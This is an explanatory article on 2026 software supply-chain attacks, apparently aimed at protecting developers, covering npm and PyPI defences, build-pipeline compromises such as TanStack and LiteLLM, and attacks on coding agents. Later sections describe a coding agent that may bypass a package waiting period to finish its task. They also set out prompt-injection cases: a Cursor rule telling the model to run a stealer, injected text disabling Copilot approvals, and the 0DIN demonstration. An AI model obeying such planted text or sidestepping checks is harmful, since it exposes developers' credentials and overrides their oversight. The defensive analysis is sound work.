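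A lockfile protects a developer until she next updates. Adding a new package can also bring in dozens of dependencies that the lockfile didn't contain, at whatever versions are current. Many teams use bots that propose updates, and ESLint's maintainers warned against services that merge them automatically. If an update adds a malicious version to the lockfile, every colleague who installs from it will get that version.

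In Python, pinning a package's version number without a hash gives weaker protection than pinning both, because a release can contain several files and a maintainer could add new ones later. A thief with a publishing token could have added a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. Seth Larson of PyPI said in the announcement that he knew of no attack that had added malicious files to old releases (quoted in Willison, 2026).

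### Install-script controls

npm 12 skips unapproved install scripts and also blocks less obvious ways to run code during installation. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) describes attacks that used a small build file instead of a script. Earlier versions of npm treat the file as a request to compile code and run what it contains, while scanners that check only the script fields miss it.

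It also refuses dependencies fetched directly from Git repositories or web addresses unless the developer allows them. Git dependencies could replace the Git program that npm runs, and so execute code even with install scripts switched off, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026).

When npm skips a script, it prints a warning and finishes the installation. Some packages fail later, when a program needs a part that was never compiled or downloaded. Gooding names the image library sharp and the browser-testing tool Playwright among those that need approval. npm can list the packages waiting for approval and the command each one would run. It can't show what the command does, such as which files it reads. Ines should approve only the few packages she needs, because the default protects her only from packages she has not approved.

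Gooding writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, so the new default blocks the most common method. Attackers were already using other methods, though. The node-ipc malware in May had no install script and started when a program loaded the package. The Agent Framework malware used a type of file that Python processes every time it starts, so it ran even if nobody used the framework. Since pip is a Python program, running pip to remove the package could start the malware again.

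The attackers who targeted Tensorlake still used an install script three months after npm 12 came out, presumably because enough developers and build machines were running older versions to make it worthwhile.

### Isolated installs

Ines can also assume that some malware will run, and install packages where there is little to steal. A container or virtual machine can hold the project folder without her home directory, which contains her SSH keys, browser profile and npm token. She has to run the project there too. If she installs packages in the container but starts the web service on her laptop, malware that waits for the package to load will have access to those files.

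After the Agent Framework attack, Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that teams should install from an internal copy of approved packages. He also recommended deleting build environments after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. Coder benefits from this advice, but the advice does address what the malware did.

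An isolated environment can still hold valuable access. Paulsen points out that a build system able to request new cloud tokens "is itself a credential", so removing its stored keys doesn't remove its access. Network rules are also hard to get right. ChainDrop sent stolen credentials to a public GitHub repository, and most developers have to allow connections to GitHub. The node-ipc malware could send data through DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses, so a rule covering only web traffic would miss it.

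### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, the package manager ignores any release younger than a set age and picks an older one, in the hope that somebody else finds any malware in the meantime. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. pnpm's developers say that in most cases the registry removes a malicious version within an hour. *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"* puts the time at hours for the vast majority of attacks on PyPI. These figures cover only malware that somebody found, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

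The main package managers have different defaults:

| Tool | Package code during installation | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Skips install scripts that the developer has not approved | None unless set, in days |
| pnpm 11 | Blocks install scripts that the developer has not approved | One day, adjustable in minutes |
| pip 26.2 | Has no install scripts, but building a package from source can run its code | None unless set |

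pnpm has blocked install scripts by default since January 2025, eighteen months before npm, Robert found by checking the release dates. The one-day wait arrived with version 11 in April 2026, as its lead maintainer describes in Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists the defaults that changed in npm, and a waiting period isn't among them. pip gained an option for a wait of a set number of days in April, and PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), which introduces pip 26.2, mentions no new default.

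Ines therefore has to turn on the wait herself in npm and pip, and she should check the units. npm counts days, while pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, read a plain number as minutes. *ARTIFACTORY* (Mansharof, 2026), a support guide from the software company JFrog, explains this but then recommends entering 7 in Yarn for a seven-day wait, which by its own explanation would last seven minutes.

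### Which attacks a one-day wait would have stopped

Suppose Ines had a one-day wait in every package manager and ran an update soon after each malicious release. The last column shows what switching off install scripts alone would have done.

| Attack | Time to discovery or removal | One-day wait | Install scripts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| eslint-scope (2018) | Just under 2 hours | Stops it | Stops it |
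| ChainDrop, first releases | About a day or less | Probably stops it | Stops it |
| Tensorlake | About 11 minutes | Stops it | Stops it |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 31 minutes, then about 8 | Stops it | No effect |
| Fake Codex interface | Harmless for a month, then malicious | Uncertain | No effect |
| MALFEX's main package | Still on npm when researchers last checked | No effect | Stops it |
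| PromptMink | Seven months for the whole campaign | Probably little effect | Uncertain |

A waiting period and script blocking fail against different attacks, so there is good reason to use both. If Ines had only blocked scripts, as npm 12 does, she would still have run the Agent Framework malware. A waiting period alone would have let her install MALFEX's main package at any time.

*Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign of eight malicious npm packages that began in August 2023. The campaign targets Windows, and one of its programs steals saved browser passwords, cookies and cryptocurrency wallet data. The package function-flag, which makes pictures out of text characters, accounts for 37,419 of the campaign's 40,767 downloads. Clubic's *MALFEX* reports that function-flag and two other packages were still on npm when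 the security company Checkmarx last checked before publishing its findings in October 2026.

Two of the three packages, including function-flag, had no entry in OSV, a public database of security advisories. The third package's entry covered only two of its four malicious versions. A scanner that relies on such advisories would have passed function-flag even after a three-year wait.

The package codexui-android offered a web interface for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It worked as described and drew more than 29,000 weekly downloads. After about a month, an update began stealing Codex login tokens, including one that doesn't expire, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads*. The source code on GitHub never contained the malicious code, so developers who reviewed it there would not have found the theft. A waiting period before installation applies to each new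 release, but it would have helped here only if someone had noticed the change within a day.

Popular packages have the most people and scanners watching them, which may be why attacks on them are found so much faster. A waiting period probably protects Ines more when she updates a well-known package than when she tries an obscure one.

#### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

If everyone waits a day to install new releases, malicious ones may take a day longer to discover. InfoQ (2026) reports that when pnpm introduced its default delay, commenters on the forum Hacker News debated whether it would help detection. The 2018 theft gives the objection some support, because a user's report brought it to light.

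Detection depends less on users now because security companies examine new releases themselves. StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket caught the malicious Agent Framework versions. Waiting to install a new release gives such companies time to examine it, and they can do most of that work even if no ordinary developers install it.

Attackers can adapt by making malware harder to find in its first days. *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a February 2026 worm that waited 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines before its second, deeper search. But its first stage stole credentials immediately, so waiting a day before installing a new version might still have been enough. One of the three malicious node-ipc versions activated only on machines running one particular project. A scanner that runs a package and watches what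 it does would probably miss that, but one that reads the code could still find it.

#### Security fixes and other costs

Willison accepts that delaying a release that fixes a security flaw gives attackers more time to use the flaw, and he recommends following security advisories closely. Several tools now let security fixes through automatically. Nesbitt explains that GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, waits three days before proposing an ordinary update but proposes security updates without that wait. pnpm's audit command adds the fixed version to a list of exceptions so that it can be installed at once.

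Waiting periods can also break builds. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes updates in which Dependabot's lockfile included a dependency published only hours before, so pnpm blocked the installation. Developers who often see such errors may turn off the waiting period altogether.

Nesbitt uses a seven-day wait as his baseline. That seems a reasonable setting for Ines in npm and pip, with exceptions for specific security fixes. If a week causes too much trouble, shortening the wait would be better than removing it, because even one day would have stopped most of the fast attacks in the table.

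### When an agent picks the package

A coding agent may propose a package from memory and install it immediately, but language models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. They can repeat the same invented name for different users, so an attacker can register it on npm or PyPI and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older practice of registering misspelt versions of popular names.

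In August 2026 the research group OpenSourceMalware analysed packages from an npm campaign that it classed as slopsquatting. The malware ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) counts nearly 800 malicious packages with AI-written descriptions, but describes their names as imitations of real package names. Neither account shows that an agent installed any of the packages because a model had invented its name.

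The PromptMink campaign comes closer to showing an agent's part in such a theft. The security company ReversingLabs attributes it to a North Korean group that targets cryptocurrency developers, and tracked more than 60 packages and 300 versions over seven months. The attackers published useful-looking packages that contained no malware but depended on others that did. These packages kept their reputation when the attackers had to replace a malicious one.

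In February 2026, a commit added one of the malicious packages, @validate-sdk/v2, as a dependency of an autonomous trading agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that the commit named Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The co-author line shows that the model helped with the commit, but the developer may have chosen the package. The package was described as a data validation tool, but it gave the attackers access to secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. ReversingLabs says that attackers increasingly design packages to appeal to coding assistants. If so, a clear description that matches a common request may lead an agent to install a malicious package, much as a familiar name can lead a person to install one.

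Ines can let her agent suggest packages but require her approval for any command that adds one. Before approving, she should look up the exact name on the registry and check how long the package has existed, who publishes it and what it depends on. These checks would expose many newly registered names. They might not have caught the fake Codex interface, which had many users and clean public code.

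Her waiting period also applies when the agent runs npm, but the agent can bypass it by adding an option to the command. It might do this even without an attack. When npm blocks a release for being too new, the error message suggests that the version may not exist, and the agent may look for a way around the error to finish its task. Ines should refuse any install command that sets the minimum age to zero unless she asked for that release herself.

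## Running build jobs and publishing packages

Ines can refuse an install command that her agent proposes on her laptop, but nobody is watching when a build job runs one. The job installs the same packages, often with access to cloud and publishing credentials. Many jobs also start automatically when someone outside the project proposes a change or writes a comment, so an attacker may be able to start one without stealing anything first.

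### One release and its credentials

Suppose Ines releases a new version of her library with a single build job and a stored npm token.

1. She pushes the new version to GitHub with her own GitHub token. GitHub reads a workflow file in the repository, which lists the job's steps, and starts a fresh server to run them.
2. GitHub gives the job a temporary GitHub token, and the job downloads the code with it. The token stops working when the job ends, but until then it may be able to change the repository as well as read it.
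3. The job runs some ready-made steps written by other people, which GitHub calls actions. One of them might install the JavaScript tools.
4. The job restores a cache, a store of packages that an earlier job saved to avoid downloading them again. It installs whatever is missing and runs the tests. None of this needs another credential, but code from hundreds of packages is now running on the server.
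5. The job takes the npm token from the repository's build settings and publishes the package. For her employer's web service, it would use a cloud key here to put the new version on the company's servers.

Only the last step needs the npm token, but all the steps from step 2 onward run on the same server. In May 2026, attackers altered a popular action called issues-helper so that it read credentials from the memory of the GitHub program that runs the job, according to The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026). Code in an early step can therefore steal a credential that Ines meant for a later one.

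### Trusted publishing and signed provenance

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored npm token. Ines sets it up once by registering with npm the repository and workflow file that may publish her library. At each release, the job requests a signed statement from GitHub that identifies its repository, workflow file and branch. The job sends this statement to npm, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the repository and workflow file with Ines's settings. If they match, npm returns a short-lived token for publishing the package. Ines can then delete the permanent token, the credential she ranked highest on her list, from the build settings and her laptop.

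A successful match proves only that the request came from a job that GitHub ran for the named workflow. Someone other than Ines may have started the job, and its code may be harmful.

The same job can attach signed provenance, which records the repository, commit and workflow that produced the package. The missing record exposes a package uploaded from a thief's own computer, but provenance can't expose a thief who controls the real build job, as the keyv maintainer's account takeover showed in August. The recorded commit may even be clean if the malicious code entered while the job was running.

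Checking only that a package has provenance is also weaker than checking what the provenance records. In the June 2026 attack on Red Hat's npm packages, every check passed. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm accepted releases from a workflow file with the trusted name on any branch, so the attacker could publish from a throwaway branch without changing the protected main branch. The provenance correctly recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody checked that field. A rule requiring releases to come from the main branch would have rejected the packages.

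Researchers at Bloom Security found another gap, which they named SlugFest. npm identified the trusted repository by its name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent ID. If a maintainer gave up a GitHub name and a stranger registered it, the stranger could run a build job that matched npm's settings without stealing any credentials. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million downloads in total. The count covers packages that someone could have hijacked, whether or not anyone did. GitHub released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages, but that doesn't mean the package contained malware.

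### How a stranger's code reaches a release

Some projects let strangers start the job that publishes their packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes a workflow in the openapi-react-query-codegen project that let any GitHub user trigger the publishing of a trial version by commenting on a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The job downloaded the proposed code and ran its install script while holding permission to request an npm publishing token.

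Attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, through a longer series of steps. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from jobs that test outsiders' pull requests. It also offers a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs a job with the main project's permissions and is meant for tasks such as adding labels. TanStack used this trigger for a job that ran outsiders' code.

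Appwrite's *TanStack Start npm supply chain attack* describes how the attacker's code then put malicious files into the package cache, which the job saved where the main project's jobs could use it. A later release job restored the cache and so ran the malicious code, which copied the release job's identity token from memory and used it to publish to npm.

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). TanStack used trusted publishing, so there was no stored npm token to steal, and the attacker never edited the release workflow.

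The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attacker got into some internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the credentials or accessed user data. But the repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which let computers recognise the apps as genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until June 12 to update their apps.

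OpenAI was already introducing waiting periods for new packages after an earlier incident. The two devices did not yet have the new settings, which the company says would have prevented the download. Two ordinary laptops could access the signing certificates because they were stored in source code repositories. A release system that signs apps without handing out the certificates would have kept the malware from reaching them.

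### Setting up a safer release

Ines can start with the job's permissions. A short personal guide, hari7261's *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)* (2026), recommends giving build jobs read-only access to the repository by default and letting only the publishing job request an identity token. With these settings, malicious code in a test job can't push changes to her library or get an identity token to publish it to npm.

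A maintainer who tests and publishes in a single job should split it in two. The test job runs on every pull request and has no access to secrets. The release job runs only for the main branch and on a different server, so code in the tests can't read its memory. The release job should also build the package itself. If it published a file made by the test job, a malicious dependency could alter that file during testing without needing a credential.

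The release job shouldn't restore a cache that the test job can write to. In TanStack's case, the attacker's code passed from the test job to the release job through a shared cache, even though the jobs had separate permissions. The release job can instead install everything afresh from the lockfile with install scripts off, which adds a little time to each release. The build tools still have to run, and a compromised one could tamper with the package, so a library with fewer build tools is easier to protect.

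Actions need the same care as packages. A workflow file usually refers to an action by a tag, such as `v3`, and whoever controls the action can move the tag to different code. The attackers who altered issues-helper moved every one of its tags. The security company StepSecurity found that only workflows using the full identifier of a known-good commit were safe. A commit's identifier is calculated from its contents, so it can't be moved to different code as a tag can. Ines has to update these identifiers from time to time, and a waiting period makes sense for those updates too. Using a commit identifier doesn't protect against changes to anything the action downloads while it runs.

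Finally, a project can have a person approve each release, using either npm's staged releases or a GitHub environment. An environment is a named group of settings and secrets that a job can use only after meeting certain conditions. Ines can make her approval one of those conditions and tell npm to accept releases only from jobs that run in the environment. The approval should depend on something that a thief with her tokens doesn't have, such as a physical security key. Otherwise, an attacker with an owner's GitHub token may be able to give the approval or remove the requirement.

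### LiteLLM's two compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many AI providers, so a server running it tends to hold several providers' keys. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

In the first attack, on March 24, two malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its build jobs. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that five days earlier, the group TeamPCP had used a Trivy service account to release a malicious version of the scanner and alter 75 of the 76 tags on Trivy's GitHub action. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

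Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. SOCRadar (2026), a threat intelligence company, cites an analysis from the same month that found the exposure had begun earlier, so the data may not all have been collected in 40 minutes.

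LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, its chief executive, Dholakia, describes isolated environments for tests, separate repositories for testing and release, and trusted publishing to PyPI. Publishing also required approval from an account tied to one laptop in the office.

These measures are sensible, and most match the advice above, but they failed in October because the attacker already had an owner's access. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) follows the company's own analysis of the attack. On May 27, someone committed a LiteLLM settings file containing the master key to an internal agent platform to a public repository. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

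On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. Proposing changes needs little access, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to run build jobs on temporary branches. These jobs collected two engineers' tokens, and the attacker deleted the job records minutes later.

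On October 21, the attacker overrode the branch protection and changed the release job to take its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real BerriAI/litellm. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to release fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM (2026) wrote that the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

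The approval rule from a week earlier might have stopped this, because the attacker could not use either stolen token to act for the laptop-bound account. With an owner's token, though, the attacker might have found a way to change the rule. Revoking the master key in May would have stopped the whole chain.

The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads in that time, which can include repeated downloads by the same build systems. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon keys could access. A one-day waiting period in pip would have protected most developers, but not anyone who pulled the Docker image tagged `latest`, which delivered the malicious build for more than two hours.

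Reading LiteLLM's source code would not have exposed the attack, because the official code for the affected version contained no malware, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But the container image's build record named the lookalike repository, so a program that compared the repository's exact name with the expected one could have rejected the image.

In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with signatures tied to the build job's identity. The verification command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) checks that a particular workflow file on the main branch produced the image. Attackers can no longer steal a stored signing key, but one who can rewrite that workflow, as this attacker did, would still get a valid signature.

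### Build jobs planted with stolen accounts

In the GhostAction campaign, attackers used a developer's stolen GitHub credentials to add a workflow file to every repository the developer could change. The file added a build job that collected the credentials in the repository's build settings and sent them to the attackers' server. The first wave, in September 2025, took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories, according to GitGuardian's *GhostAction campaign*.

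GhostAction returned in 2026 on a far larger scale. ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*, which relays GitGuardian's findings, reports that attackers used about 1,900 accounts to plant workflows in more than 30,000 repositories, mostly on October 8 and 9. They tried to take 3,174 secrets, including cloud keys and AI provider keys. Nobody has established how many they got or how they obtained the GitHub credentials, though StepSecurity suspects they used tokens from earlier leaks.

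The attackers disguised the workflow as a security audit. It also searched each repository's full history, so it could find a key a developer had deleted from the code but never revoked. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) adds that the attackers reached repositories inactive for a decade. They also reached a project owned by Uber, because its original author still had write access. An employer can prevent this kind of access by removing write permissions that people no longer need.

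Since July 28, GitHub has held suspicious build jobs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that every public job Wiz examined from Gheist, a similar campaign, was still on hold. The hold doesn't apply to private repositories, where Wiz saw the attackers' jobs finish. It also missed some of GhostAction's jobs, which ran successfully in October until GitHub began blocking that workflow on the 9th. The waves on October 10 and 12 extracted nothing.

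By October 5, owners had removed the malicious workflows from only 124 of 772 affected repositories, and in 92 cases the attackers reused a workflow left over from 2025. In November, the wfx-loot campaign was more likely to hit accounts that GhostAction had already hit, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026).

Ines can reduce the number of secrets such a job could find. With trusted publishing, she doesn't need to store an npm token in her build settings, and the large cloud providers accept a similar proof of identity in place of a stored key. She can put any remaining secrets in the environment that jobs can use only with her approval. An environment without an approval rule offers little protection, since one version of the Gheist tool could take secrets from environments too.

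An attacker with a developer's GitHub access can also change the company's product. On November 19, 2026, the password manager company 1Password began investigating signs that an attacker had accessed an employee's corporate GitHub account. According to the company's statement, quoted in Birchtree's *1Password’s security incident* (2026), the attacker used the account to view source code and push malicious code to backend services, which then downloaded customers' names, email addresses and account data.

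The attacker also reached 1Password's build system, and the company replaced the infrastructure secrets stored there, according to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026). Customers' vaults stayed closed because 1Password's servers don't hold the passwords or secret keys needed to open them. Malicious code in the apps would have been more dangerous, because customers type their passwords there, but the company reports that its apps kept working normally.

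1Password has not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Computer Crime Research Center's *1Password Discloses Breach via Employee GitHub Account* (2026) reports that the company has promised a root-cause analysis in the coming weeks. Until 1Password publishes it, it is hard to judge which of the settings above would have helped, or whether anyone had to review the malicious code before it went live.

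## Opening repositories and adding extensions to a coding agent

An attacker who can push code to a company's repository can also run commands on the laptops of the people who work on it. Each morning Ines opens the repository for her employer's web service in her editor and starts a coding agent in the same folder. Both programs read files from that folder as they start, and some of those files can make them run a command. Ines also adds extensions, skills and tool servers to the editor and agent, mostly from people she doesn't know.

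A malicious file in a repository can contain a setting that makes the editor or agent run a command at a certain moment, without any decision by the language model. It can also contain text that leads the model to run the command. Even a model that never followed injected instructions would not prevent the first kind of attack.

### Settings files that run commands

Many tools let a project carry its own settings so that everyone on a team works the same way. These settings can include commands that run automatically, for example to tidy the code after each edit or to start a program when somebody opens the project. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, call these commands hooks, and VS Code calls them tasks.

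On June 3, 2026, Miasma, a worm from the Shai-Hulud family, used these features to steal credentials. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examines a commit to mantine-datatable, a library for displaying tables. The commit's title mentioned a routine dependency update, but the commit added a 4.3 MB credential stealer and five ways to start it: settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code, and a changed npm test command. The worm pushed the same commit to five of the maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds. SafeDep found the hooks in 123 repositories, including some of Microsoft's. When SafeDep checked again later in June, 70% of them were still infected, according to its *Miasma Worm*.

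Cloning an infected repository is safe, because git only copies the files. The stealer runs when a tool acts on one of them. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* compares what has to happen first:

| File | Tool | When it takes effect | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | A session starts | A question about trusting the folder |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI | A session starts | The same question, and a new warning if the command changes |
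| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code | The folder opens | Restricted Mode, until the developer trusts the folder |
| `.cursor/rules/` | Cursor | The agent reads the rule | The model may decline to follow it |
| `package.json` scripts | npm | Somebody runs the tests | Nothing |
| `Gemfile` | Bundler, a package manager for Ruby | Any Bundler command | Nothing |

The trust question protects developers less than it appears to, because they answer it only once per folder. After that, Claude Code runs the folder's hooks at every session without displaying anything. If Ines trusted her employer's project in March and in June pulls a malicious commit that adds a hook, Claude Code will run the hook without asking again. Claude Code also skips the question when a script runs it with nobody present, as a build job would.

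This explains why two accounts of the attack seem to disagree. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, writes that several of the hooks in a later version of the worm run without a prompt, while SafeDep describes a prompt that developers click through. Both are right about some folders. The version Fogel describes reached 73 Microsoft repositories, where developers would have had good reason to trust code that seemed to come from their colleagues, but the worm had pushed it with a stolen token.

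Some flaws let a repository act before the developer had answered the question. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, demonstrated three problems in Claude Code, which Anthropic fixed between August and December 2025:

- The trust dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", but hooks ran as soon as the developer accepted it, with no further question. Anthropic made the warning clearer.
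- A repository's settings could approve its own tool servers in advance. Their start commands then ran while the trust dialog was still waiting for an answer.
- A setting could replace the address of Anthropic's servers with an attacker's. Claude Code sent the developer's API key there before she had decided whether to trust the folder.

The researchers also showed that a stolen key could expose a whole team's files. Anthropic's service blocked them from downloading uploaded files, so they had Claude copy a file and downloaded the copy. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes further ways to run code before the dialog, including one through the project's Git settings. Since the dialog may come too late, Ines should keep the agent up to date and read an unfamiliar project's settings before she starts it.

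npm 12's block on install scripts doesn't help here, as Backslash Security points out, because the hook is already in the repository. The attack on keyv in August 2026 used both routes. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that besides adding an install script to the packages, the worm committed five files to every branch it could reach. A developer could avoid every malicious package and still run the worm by opening a colleague's project.

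Attackers also give developers a reason to open a repository. In the PolinRider campaign, which researchers link to North Korea, fake recruiters send applicants a programming test that contains malware. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) lists VS Code tasks among the campaign's methods. In 375 repositories, the attackers instead hid the malware in ordinary Python files. Some of these were `conftest.py` files, which Python's most popular testing tool loads automatically, so a developer who had checked every settings file would still run the malware when running the tests.

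### Text that persuades the model

According to SafeDep, Miasma had no hook to use in Cursor, so it used a rule, which is text that Cursor adds to every conversation about the project. The rule contained an instruction to run the stealer to set up the project. Fogel found that the later version looked for the settings of fourteen agents and AI systems. It ran commands directly through Claude Code and VS Code, but relied on instructions to the model in Copilot, Windsurf and Aider.

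eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites tests on Copilot and Cursor in which prompt injection had success rates as high as 84%.

An attacker can also use prompt injection to change a coding agent's settings. In 2025, Copilot in VS Code and Cursor could both write certain project files without approval. Injected text could get Copilot to add a setting that turned off its approval prompts (CVE-2025-53773). It could also get Cursor's agent to create a configuration file for a tool server, and Cursor then ran the command in that file (CVE-2025-54135). Microsoft and Cursor fixed these flaws that summer. The general remedy is to require the developer's approval before an agent edits files that control its own permissions.

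#### The 0DIN demonstration

The text can look harmless. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. The researchers built a repository for an invented deployment tool and asked Claude Code to get it running.

The agent installed the listed packages and tried to use the tool, which stopped with an error. The error message included a command for initialising the tool, and the agent ran it, as many developers would have done. That command started a setup script, which looked up a DNS text record and ran its contents as a command. This gave the researchers remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions, including access to any keys in the environment. The terminal displayed only that the environment was ready.

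The repository's setup script contained a line that ran whatever text a stranger's server returned, and a careful reader would have had reason to stop on seeing it. Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code, which is true of the final command. That command was kept in a DNS record, which an attacker could edit at any time. They give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

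They recommend that agents show the developer what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. Until agents do this, Ines has to read the script herself or run the setup somewhere that holds no credentials.

#### testmetest

The testmetest worm spread through npm packages and planted settings and instructions in real projects. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that the security company JFrog found it in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners. JFrog traced activity in genuine repositories back to July. SafeDep, which had examined the packages published in October 2026, had thought the worm was confined to accounts the attackers controlled.

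The infected repositories contained start-up settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code, and both a rule and a tool-server file for Cursor. These pointed to a JavaScript file of about 13 MB. GitHub's code search doesn't index files that large, and JFrog's first attempts to fetch the contents through GitHub returned almost nothing, so it recovered the malware by reading the stored Git objects directly. Owners who searched GitHub for known malicious code would therefore have missed the malware, even though the small settings files were visible.

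The count measures infected repositories. It doesn't show how many developers opened one, or how many of their tools then ran the malware.

### Editor extensions

An editor extension usually runs with the developer's permissions. Many editors update extensions automatically, so a malicious version can reach a developer who does nothing more than open a project.

On May 18, 2026, an attacker published version 18.95.0 of Nx Console, an extension with more than 2.2 million installations. The Hacker News reports that this version fetched a credential stealer within seconds of a developer opening any project. The stealer looked for npm, GitHub and Amazon credentials, the contents of 1Password vaults, and Claude Code's configuration.

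The theft began a week earlier with the attack on TanStack. According to Hsu's *Postmortem*, an Nx contributor was working on an outside project and installed a TanStack package that was 77 minutes old. The project's seven-day waiting period should have blocked the package, but the project also specified a version of pnpm that was too old to support the setting and ignored it without a warning. The malware took the contributor's GitHub token and was using it within 74 seconds. The attackers needed only one person's access because any core contributor could publish Nx Console without a second person's approval.

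The malicious version was on Microsoft's extension marketplace for about 17 minutes. The often-quoted figure of 11 minutes counts only from when the marketplace emailed a maintainer about the new version. The maintainer wasn't expecting a release and withdrew it. The malicious version lasted about 36 minutes on Open VSX, another extension marketplace, which sends no such email.

The number of victims is still unclear. Microsoft counted 28 installations and Open VSX 41 downloads, while Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates. If so, 28 is far too low, since most people would have received the malicious version as an update. The number of activations isn't the number of victims either, because one person can activate an extension several times.

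One victim worked at GitHub. Voss reports in *Your Editor Extensions Run as You* that the attacker used this access to copy around 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, and that GitHub confirmed the breach two days after the release.

Nx now requires a second person to approve each release of the extension. Ines can't require that of the makers of her extensions, but she can turn off automatic updates and wait a few days before installing new versions. A one-day delay would have avoided both this release and the malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace in October. She can also remove extensions she no longer uses, since each one adds a publisher whose account a thief could take over.

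### Tool servers

A tool server provides an agent with tools, each with a description that the model reads to decide when to use the tool. Someone who controls the server can put instructions in those descriptions or in the results the tools return.

SANDWORM_MODE, the February 2026 worm that waited at least two days before its deeper search, also installed its own tool server. It arrived in 19 npm packages with names similar to those of popular software, including misspellings of Claude Code. Its second stage added the rogue server to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and the VS Code AI extension Continue.

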